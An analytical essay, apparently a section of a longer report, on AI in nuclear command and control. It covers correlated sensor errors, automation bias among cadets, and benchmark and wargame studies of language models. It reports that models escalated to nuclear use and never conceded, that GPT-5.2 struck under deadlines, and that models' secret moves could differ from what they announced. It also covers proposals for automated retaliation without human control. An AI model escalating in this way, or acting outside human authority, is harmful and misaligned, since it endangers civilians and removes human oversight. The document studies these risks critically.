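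AI still seems to have made the error easier to commit and harder to spot. Without a chatbot, an analyst would have had to write down a reason for thinking the cargo was nuclear, and a reviewer could have questioned it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching them. The use of AI is growing, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to make the military "AI-first", with AI supporting decisions from planning campaigns to executing strikes.

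The episode shows how a chatbot's mistake could reach an emergency conference. Officers who assess a missile warning also consider what they have recently heard about the other country, and some of that comes from reports like this one. A rule about AI in nuclear command systems would probably not have covered the ordinary intelligence tool the analyst was using. The episode involved no missile warning and no nuclear forces, so it cannot show what would happen to such a mistake in the conference.

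The formula for false alarms shows roughly how much such a report could matter. In the calm-period example, the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000,000 and an alarm had a 9% chance of being real. If false intelligence about the other side's preparations led officers to put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, they would judge the same alarm 91% likely to be real. The false report would raise their confidence about as much as a second sensor would, even though the warning system itself had not changed.

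The check that worked was slow. Officials went back to the underlying intelligence, much as the officers of 1979 went back to the direct sensor feeds, and they had time to do so because a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean. In a missile alert, officers would have a few minutes to check the sensor data and almost no time to trace where last week's intelligence came from.

### One model behind two sensors

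In the calm-period example, confirmation by a second sensor raised the chance that an alarm was real from 9% to about 91%, but only because the two sensors' errors were independent. Out of 1,000 such alarms, 90 would be real and 910 false. A second sensor that detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms would confirm about 89 real alarms and 9 false ones.

Now suppose that one AI model processes the data from both sensors, and that when it misreads the first, it has a 50% chance of repeating the error on the second. It would wrongly confirm 455 of the 910 false alarms by repeating its error, and about 5 of the rest through independent errors. The confirmed alarms would then include 89 real attacks and about 460 false alarms, so a confirmed alarm would be only about 16% likely to be real. The officers would still believe it was 91% likely, because their screens would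 show two sensors in agreement and they are trained to assume that the two err independently.

If *s* is the share of false alarms on which the model repeats its error, the probability that a confirmed alarm is real is

0.09 × 0.99 / (0.09 × 0.99 + 0.91 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01)).

| Share of false alarms on which the model repeats its error | What officers think the alarm means | True probability of an attack |
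|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 91% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% | 47% |
| 50% | 91% | 16% |
| 100% | 91% | 9% |

The figure of one half is invented and may be too high, because satellites measure heat and radars measure echoes, so glare that fools a model in satellite data will not appear in radar data. But an error could carry over in other ways. To save time, designers might let the model use the satellite report to decide which faint radar echoes are missiles. The radar's "confirmation" would then partly repeat the satellite report. The model might also use the same false intelligence to interpret data from both sensors. If the error carried over in only about 9% of false alarms, a confirmed warning would have just an even chance of being real.

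Shared errors can hide a real attack as well. If two independent sensors each miss 1% of attacks, both will miss about 1 in 10,000. If one model handles the data from both, and half of its misses on one sensor recur on the other, the figure rises to about 1 in 200.

Giving each sensor its own model would help, but two models trained on the same simulated attacks could still make the same mistakes. A more reliable protection, which worked in 1979, is to let officers see each sensor's data before any shared software has processed it. That takes time and trained staff, both of which AI is supposed to save.

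### Whether AI would buy time

Saltini and colleagues present decision-support software as a way to ease the conflict between careful thought and short missile flight times. The hope is that AI would do routine work faster, leaving the president more time to decide. This would help only if software can shorten the delays, the time saved comes when it is useful, and the president spends it thinking.

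In Blair's timeline, the warning teams take about three minutes to assess a satellite detection, and officers take another five to reach the president and the advisers. If AI halved both times, the briefing would end at minute 6 instead of minute 10, and the president would have 13 minutes instead of nine to decide about an attack by land-based missiles. That would be a large gain, but the assumption is generous, because a sleeping official may not answer even if software dials every number at once.

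However, those four minutes would come before the radars detected anything, because AI cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner. The radars would still detect the attack between minutes 10 and 15, and the last moment for saving every silo missile would still be minute 19, so the president would still have four to nine minutes after radar confirmation. The extra time would add no new evidence about whether the attack was real, but it could be valuable for asking questions and understanding the options, particularly to a successor who had never seen them.

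Saving time after the decision would be more useful, because it would move the deadline back and let the president wait longer for evidence. But there is less time to save, since sending the order takes about a minute and the missiles need about five minutes to leave their silos. Some of the remaining delay is deliberate. Hays points out that the locks on nuclear weapons slow the process to allow a last human check, which conflicts with software designed for speed.

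The president might also use the saved minutes to act sooner. Strategic Command says it wants to "accelerate" decisions, and Hays describes the conventional networks as meant to work faster than an adversary can decide. If officers brought the same aim to a nuclear conference, a president who got the briefing at minute 6 might feel pressed to choose by minute 8, without any radar evidence. An earlier briefing would not help a president who, like some participants in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, chose a strike just to end the experience. An opponent that expected faster American decisions might speed up its own.

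Saving time with AI can give the president a dangerous choice when submarine missiles are aimed at the silos. The deadline for launching every silo missile is minute 7, but the normal briefing ends at minute 10, which leaves the president little choice except to wait. If AI helped end the briefing at minute 6, the president could launch the whole silo force after a minute's thought. A supporter of launch on warning would call that an improvement, because the missiles might escape the attack.

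Supporters can answer that haste depends on procedure, and that a government could require officers to use the saved minutes for a second check. That is true, and exercises could test whether the minutes are actually used. If stand-in presidents who were briefed four minutes earlier also gave their orders four minutes earlier, AI would have given them no extra time to decide.

AI has a better chance of buying time by making it safer to wait. Rerouting messages around destroyed links, finding a successor quickly and working out which forces have survived would reduce the harm of waiting through a real attack. In the earlier calculation, a president who thought a mistaken launch ten times as bad as that harm needed to be 91% sure before launching. If better communications halved the harm, the president would need to be about 95% sure. A president who trusted the network could wait for the first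 explosions, as Borger did in the simulation, and would not need a model to judge the warning in six minutes. But this software would have to work for the first time in a network that nuclear explosions had just damaged, and no exercise can fully reproduce those conditions.

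## Experiments on people using AI and on language models in simulated crises

AI would be safer in the command chain if officers doubted its mistakes as readily as they doubted the false alarms on their screens in 1979 and 1980, and if it seldom recommended anything reckless. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately, some by measuring how people treat an algorithm's advice and others by asking language models to advise or lead countries in simulated crises.

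### How cadets and civilians treated an algorithm's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives a military example of aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, according to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

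In May 2025, researchers tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and cadets could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

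Horowitz and Kahn had run this experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia. The results, published in 2024, showed that people who know a little about AI can be more prone to automation bias than people who know nothing about it, a pattern like the overconfidence of beginners. To get a group comparable with the cadets, the new study used the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

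The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these trials, and cadets in 3.9%, counting trials in which the AI was right as well as those in which it was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of civilians and 8.3% of cadets would follow the AI when it was wrong. The cadets' figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 4% to 12%, because they made this mistake only 20 times.

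Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it had not (4.6%), and whether the adviser was human made little difference. The young civilians responded about equally to all four kinds of adviser. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and that military education may be part of the reason.

The cadets were also more skilled. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance, which would have given them good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but the adjustment may not have captured how hard each group was trying. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The researchers do not claim to have proved that training caused the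 difference.

Algorithm aversion was almost equal in the two groups, at 45.1% for civilians and 44.4% for cadets. These figures probably exaggerate people's distrust of the AI. The study counted 1,592 civilian trials, about as many as all the easier rounds in which civilians got AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% ≈ 1,580). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept their answer would then have been counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also warn that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

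The experiment could not show whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, which in missile warning would mean missing a real attack. The researchers would also like to test sergeants and experienced officers. They add that armed forces could themselves cause over-reliance by telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

The task resembles a duty officer's first judgement of a detection more than any other job in the nuclear chain. But the cadets could see the aircraft, whereas a warning officer might see only a picture assembled by the software. Nobody died if a cadet was wrong. Cadets also worked alone, whereas officers confer. If two officers each accepted false AI warnings 8.3% of the time and judged independently, both would accept the same one only about 0.7% of the time. But two officers on the same call, reading the same AI summary, would not be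 judging independently.

### A benchmark of nuclear choices

Tests of the models themselves began with small wargames. In one from 2024, summarised by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied agents based on five language models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer.

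In another experiment that year, researchers compared language models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis scenario with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when the scenario changed.

Jensen and Reynolds, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, built their benchmark, a standard set of test questions, with the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The rest are divided equally among arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight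 models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

There are no right answers, so the scores measure what a model tends to choose, not how good its judgement is. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

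A model's answers on one subject poorly predicted its answers on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of recommending both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%). Every model answered no at least 99% of the time when asked whether a state without nuclear weapons should build them.

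The most important result for a command chain may be how often a model gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat or strike one time in five when asked a particular question. An aide who asked once would probably not learn that the model sometimes gives this answer. An aide who asked five times would have a 67% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), and could show the president only that answer. A consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one, though, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight.

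Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and the other raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The additions raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Changing the deciding country had a larger effect, as the nuclear share across all models was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

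That difference might reflect bias or real policy. In a sample of explanations, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The researchers do not call the differences bias, because nobody has established the correct rates.

The format also left out much of what an adviser does, such as asking for more information or suggesting a private message to the other side. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The study has no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether 23% is higher than the rate among generals would be.

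### Models as leaders of rival nuclear powers

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

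In 95% of the games, at least one side reached what Payne classes as tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Threats of strategic attack occurred in 76% of games and full-scale nuclear war in three games. The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when they were losing. Nuclear actions made an opponent back down only 14% to 25% of the time, depending on how Payne counted. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

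Press coverage has used the 95% figure for different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied it to threats in the headline and to tactical strikes in the text. Payne's paper reports 95% for both. His threshold for use also counts every action higher on his list, including two that are only threats against cities, so the figure for strikes may overstate how many games included an actual strike.

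GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under a deadline. It crossed the nuclear threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and lost to every rival. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold in all eight games and won six. Near the end of one game, it used a nuclear weapon, and its reasoning included the line "there is no future turn to recover". Payne concludes that a model may appear restrained in one setting and be dangerous in another, so testers should vary the time limit as well as the scenario.

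But the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, both sides were briefed that the other was about to strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything. Payne acknowledges he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's, though he thinks the pattern is consistent enough to point to the deadline. A cleaner test would be to run the same crisis with and without a time limit.

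These deadlines also differed from a president's because a model had as long as it needed for each turn. The games therefore tested how a model reacts to reading that time is running out, not how well it works under time pressure. Launch on warning still involves similar reasoning. A staff officer whose prompt included the deadline for launching the silo missiles before they were destroyed might get a more aggressive answer than one who left it out.

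The rules also pushed the games towards escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats to destroy cities earned their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Payne also added random accidents, which could replace a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher but never with a lower one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents caused two of the three full-scale wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the software turned both into attacks on cities.

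The post's criticism is right about full-scale war, which a model deliberately chose only once in 21 games, but it explains much less about the tactical strikes. The whole tournament had 46 accidents, and Payne's records of the models' reasoning contain many deliberate decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### One model, very different results

Like *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and Payne's tournament, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested GPT-5.2. Rian Touchent, a researcher in Paris, described a board game to nine models. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, but in one version the country was certain to win without one.

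| Test of GPT-5.2 | Its role | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real nuclear state, with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader facing another nuclear power | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, in different scenarios | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Adviser to the only nuclear power in a board game | 100% of answers |

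The results vary partly because some tests count games and others count single answers. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). That could explain the 17%, but not the 100% in Payne's deadline games, which averaged about 11 turns, or in Touchent's, where the model made only one decision. GPT-5.2's willingness to recommend nuclear use depends so heavily on the rules, the goal and the opponent's ability to hit back that no single figure describes it.

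Small changes in wording had large effects on models that did not launch consistently. With the prompt in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the games it was already winning. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. When the instruction was to write the analysis in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. The Japanese analysis included "moral cost" and millions of lives, which were not in the prompt. Five of the nine models launched in most games whatever the language.

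An instruction to show reasoning, which a careful official might add to make an AI's advice easier to check, more than doubled the launch rate in this game. Touchent ran each version only 30 times, and the game was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a briefing tool. Developers have also since replaced many of the models in these three studies. Still, this sensitivity to prompts is a reason to test the exact prompts staff would use, and to retest them whenever the model changes.

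### The dispute over what simulations show

Researchers disagree about what causes the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text, which they think contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about how crises end peacefully. They think games played only by AI reveal more about the models than about how people would fight a nuclear war. Payne instead suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that looming defeat could overcome this reluctance.

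In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games. They simulated a border crisis between two AI-led nuclear states. The players found ways to end the crisis, even after one side received new tactical weapons. When League and Dawson explicitly told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear launches soon followed. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also propose any move, whereas Payne's chose from a list, and League and Dawson cannot tell which difference mattered.

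They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying only the goal and whether the players choose from a list. This would take little compute and settle much of the argument. The answer matters to a command chain because it is easy to write objectives carelessly. If the goal drives escalation, a planning tool told to "prevail" could give different advice from one told to "end the war", and officials could control that difference through the wording they choose.

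Running a simulation more times would not make a model a good stand-in for a human leader. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. In their Napoleonic wargames, an AI-led France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a George Mason University report on an Arctic wargame, found that AI players could make states look too rational and underplay a leader's psychology and domestic politics.

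The tasks also differ, since a model that plays a president weighs goals and threats, while a tool that summarises radar data must correctly report what the radar detected. How cautiously or aggressively a model plays may not predict how accurately it summarises. None of these studies measured how often a model drops a qualification or invents a detection. The studies are more relevant to software that drafts options or explains an enemy's intentions, and Payne's games resemble the weeks of a worsening crisis more than the minutes after a missile warning.

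Defenders of the simulations mostly accept this. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but that armed forces already use AI for analysis and planning, where a model's tendency to escalate could affect the options people see. League and Dawson expect teams of people and AI to make future decisions, so a wargame without the AI would misrepresent the team. They also think that knowing what advice an adversary's models are likely to give would be useful intelligence.

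In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Keay argues that simulations could help leaders find the points at which escalation tends to get out of control. Jensen and colleagues are concerned that AI advisers could make nuclear threats seem normal by repeatedly suggesting them.

These are good reasons to keep running such experiments, but they give little reason to rely on any one percentage. The percentages don't show how a model's advice would affect the person reading it. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers might not influence an experienced general at all but might strongly influence a tired deputy. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach argues for wargames on AI's influence that also examine complacency among its users. Such games would combine the two lines of research by giving human players advice from real models and measuring how their decisions change.

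### An untested case: the unprepared successor

No published experiment seems to have tested AI advice to an unprepared presidential successor. The studies above suggest opposite predictions. A model that answers questions in plain language might help a successor who, like Richard Schweiker in 1982, struggled to follow the war-plan briefing. But the civilians in the aircraft experiment, who could barely do the task, followed wrong advice about twice as often as the cadets. A successor who has never seen the war plans would find it hard to notice a mistake in a model's summary of them.

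An experiment could test this with people who resemble real successors, such as former Cabinet members, state governors and deputy secretaries. The line of succession has only 18 people, too few for a study even if all of them took part. Each participant would learn that everyone higher in the line was dead or unreachable, that sensors had reported an attack, and that four minutes remained to decide. That is the time left in the earlier calculation after a five-minute search for the successor.

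The researchers would assign participants at random to one of three briefings. The first group would hear only from an officer. The second would also get an AI summary and could question the model. The third would get the same help, with the original satellite and radar reports displayed beside it. The attack would be real in some sessions and a false alarm in others. In half of the false alarms, the AI summary would omit that the radars had detected nothing. Every participant's list of options would include waiting.

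The study would mainly measure how often each group launched in response to a false warning. Researchers should also ask participants afterwards what they thought their order would do, since a successor can make a defensible choice without understanding it. If AI advice raised the rate of mistaken launches from 30% to 50%, the study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is about 270 senior officials across the three groups, more than the 236 cadets who took part at West Point.

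Participants would know that nobody was going to die, as they did in the virtual-reality simulation of a president's decision, so their launch rates would poorly predict what a real successor would do. The differences between the three groups would be more reliable, because every group would know the crisis was simulated. Training half of each group for a day beforehand would also test whether a little preparation makes people better at catching the AI's mistakes or only more confident in it, as the nine-country survey gives some reason to fear.

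## Should a machine retaliate if the leaders are dead?

Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's Perimeter system both leave the last step of retaliation to people. In August 2019, however, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose the response approved for it and direct the forces.

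Their main concern was time. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course, could leave a president with six minutes at most. They also considered three other remedies: building forces that could absorb a first strike, striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, and putting rivals under the same time pressure until they agreed to negotiate. All three had serious drawbacks. Their AI proposal was tentative, and they conceded that AI was "no panacea". In *Strangelove redux*, a news report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) described the proposal more bluntly as giving AI control of the launch button.

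In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) added that the president would, soon after taking office, work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up the analysis of warning data and show the president the response chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would match an incoming attack to the most similar scenario and authorise the response chosen for it. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary about the switch.

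### The argument in its supporters' terms

The case for automatic retaliation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A surprise attack could kill or cut off everyone who may lawfully order retaliation.
2. Any survivors may be too slow to respond, because of confusion and damaged communications, or unwilling to.
3. An enemy that is certain of retaliation will not attack, and a response is more certain if it does not depend on anyone's survival or nerve.
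4. A machine should therefore hold the president's order in reserve and carry it out when people cannot.

Lowther and McGiffin write mostly about slowness. The point about unwillingness goes back to Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, who compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage. A computer that will retaliate whatever the consequences gives a country the same advantage.

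Lowther and McGiffin say their system would not give AI the power to decide, because the president would already have decided. They also reject using general AI and want separate algorithms for narrow tasks, such as judging whether a heat signature comes from a missile.

### Whether an attack could silence everyone

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied to the first article, arguing that Russia's new weapons had changed little. The Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, so it gives the president more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could hit a port but could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could strike Washington with little warning, but that threat has existed for decades. The United States also has missile submarines at sea at all times.

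Submarines protect the weapons but not the people entitled to order their use, so O'Brien also suggests mobile command posts, back-up communications, letters of last resort for American submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can stay up longer by refuelling in the air. These would all make a lawful order more likely to get through, without giving a machine the power to launch.

Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find the submarines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this fear and a reply from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome countermeasures. If AI did make the submarines vulnerable, automatic retaliation would have to happen before the enemy's attack took effect, because sunken submarines could not launch their missiles.

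A successor may also be alive but unable to communicate. If an attack killed the president and vice president, the Speaker of the House, who is next in line, might be in California without a working telephone. A machine could then carry out the dead president's order while the new president was still trying to get through. The new president might know that the attack was an accident, or might want a smaller response than the one ordered. Storing the order in software also would not settle whether it was still valid after the president who gave it had died.

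### Slow or unwilling survivors

Speed matters much less for retaliating after a strike that kills the leaders, because a successor who takes a day to emerge can still order the missile submarines to fire. Only the silo missiles need a launch order within minutes.

Despite the name "dead hand", the automatic mode is an automated form of launch on warning, because it responds to incoming weapons without requiring an explosion or the president's death. It therefore lacks Perimeter's main advantage, which is that it allows a leader to wait. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's RAND Corporation paper on accidental nuclear war, cites the view that this advantage could make Perimeter less dangerous than a Russian policy of launch on warning.

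Lowther and McGiffin themselves thought that AI might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree", and that a system able to learn would be hard to build because there are no nuclear wars to learn from. When O'Brien responded to their mention of the program that mastered the board game Go, he wrote that a Go board shows where every piece is, whereas in a crisis the enemy plants false data and, once fighting starts, attacks the sensors.

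A survivor who is unwilling to retaliate may be right. By then deterrence has failed, and a counterstrike could kill millions without saving many. Supporters of automation can reply that an enemy who expects this restraint is less deterred. Britain partly solves this problem by keeping its letters of last resort secret, so an enemy can't know whether they order retaliation. A machine would also remove the survivor's hesitation when it was most useful, for example after an accidental launch of a single missile.

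### Whether a rival would know and believe

A retaliation system deters only a rival that knows about it. Perimeter was secret, but Barrett suggests that its most important audience may have been Soviet generals, who would be more willing to wait before launching if they trusted it.

The rival must also believe that the system exists. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that no state would prove this by showing an enemy the source code, since the enemy might find a weakness. The rival also has reason for doubt because leaders dislike giving up control, and a state could bluff to get the benefit without building a system. The claim might be more believable from a leader who was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army. Schwartz and Horowitz think a rival might consider backing down even if it was unsure that the system existed.

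They base this on an experiment published in January as *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In it, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. People kept control of the launch in one version, while in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO's action. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and judged whether Britain should defy it. The table compares the automated threat with the one under human control.

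| Participants | Belief that Russia would launch | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 British adults, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 British adults, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 percentage points lower |

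In their first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz told the automated group that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. They dropped that sentence from the later surveys, which made those surveys harder tests. The August article reports an increase of over 13 points in the public's belief, in a sample of more than 1,000. That figure presumably comes from the second survey.

These results give only modest support to the argument for automation. A nine-point difference among 117 politicians is about ten people. The politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, but they didn't think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

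Stating the nuclear threat openly mattered more than automating it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a vague warning that does not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale of how well the threat worked on the politicians, the vague warning scored 2.5, the explicit threat 2.8 and the automated one 3.0.

The experiment also left out the hardest part of making a real threat, which is convincing the other side that the system is on. In the scenario, intelligence agencies had already confirmed that it was, and Putin was using it to protect a conquest, not to avenge a nuclear attack. Most governments already expect a nuclear state to retaliate for such an attack, so automation probably adds less to that threat. The findings are better evidence that an aggressor might be tempted to automate than that a defender should. Schwartz and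 Horowitz advise NATO countries against automation and recommend forces that can survive a first strike.

### A launch that nobody can recall

Suppose, generously, that the nine-point shift means automation would prevent 9% of decapitating attacks. If the chance of such an attack is 1% in each crisis, the machine lowers it by 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points. If a wrongful launch is as bad as a decapitating attack, the machine is worth having only if it launches wrongly in fewer than about 1 crisis in 1,100. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need to see it handle about 3,300 crises without a wrongful launch (0.9991³³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and only simulations could supply that many.

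Lowther and McGiffin propose a safeguard in which several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on an assessment before passing it on, and a person would step in if they disagreed. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. The algorithms could still make the same mistake if they shared training data or inputs.

The safeguard also fails when the leaders are dead, the situation that gives the dead hand its name. If the algorithms disagree then, nobody with launch authority can step in. The machine must either wait, which makes retaliation uncertain, or launch without the check.

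No sensor can detect a president's death, so software has to infer it from other signs. Perimeter uses two, a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership. Barrett examines how both could appear without an American attack. In October 1990, US satellites registered an asteroid exploding over the Pacific as a possible nuclear detonation, and the Pentagon took months to work out what it was. An asteroid is very unlikely to explode near a capital just as communications fail for some other reason. A terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow is a more serious problem, because the same explosion could also cut the links to the leadership.

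### Three designs that people call a dead hand

Part of the disagreement comes from using one name for different machines.

| Design | What the machine does | Who decides on the launch | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that launches | Matches an attack to a stored order and sends it | The president, in advance | The automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin |
| Machine that passes on authority | Lets a surviving crew launch once preset conditions are met | The crew | Perimeter, in most accounts |
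| Machine that reports silence | Tells officers which leaders have stopped answering | The president or a successor | No known system |

Lowther and McGiffin write that Perimeter sends the launch order once it loses contact with the leadership. They mention neither the crew nor the explosion, which makes Perimeter sound like a precedent for a machine that launches by itself. Schwartz and Horowitz do describe the official in the bunker who receives the authority, but their experiment tested a machine that launches by itself, so its results do not show how a rival would react to Perimeter.

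### A communications failure with no attack

Suppose the United States is ten days into a crisis with Russia. No one has attacked, but a fault in an overloaded network cuts off communication with the president, the vice president and the secretary of defense for 20 minutes.

A machine that launched whenever it lost contact with the leaders would start a nuclear war over a network fault. The automatic mode would not, because it must also detect incoming weapons. But during the 20-minute outage, the president could not override it if a false warning appeared. If one ten-minute false alarm occurred at a random time during the ten days, the chance that it would overlap with the outage is about 30 minutes in 14,400, or 0.2%. The risk could be much higher, since a cyberattack might cause both the outage and the false warning. If the system had no override, a convincing false alarm would trigger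 a launch even with communications working.

A machine built like Perimeter would not give its crew any authority either, because there had been no explosion. But if a faulty sensor reported one, the crew would learn that the conditions for launch had been met and, as Barrett notes of Perimeter, would have little other information. They could still wait 20 minutes until the president was back in contact, when the machine should cancel their authority. Whether they did would depend on their orders and temperament, as it did for the officers aboard B-59.

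If the machine only reported silence, officers would see that three leaders on the same network had stopped answering at the same moment, which would point to a fault. The officers would try other links and start looking for the Speaker in case they were wrong. The worst likely error would be to assume the leaders were dead and treat the Speaker as president, leaving two people claiming launch authority when the network recovered. To make this less likely, the software could show when each leader last answered and which links had failed, without estimating who was alive.

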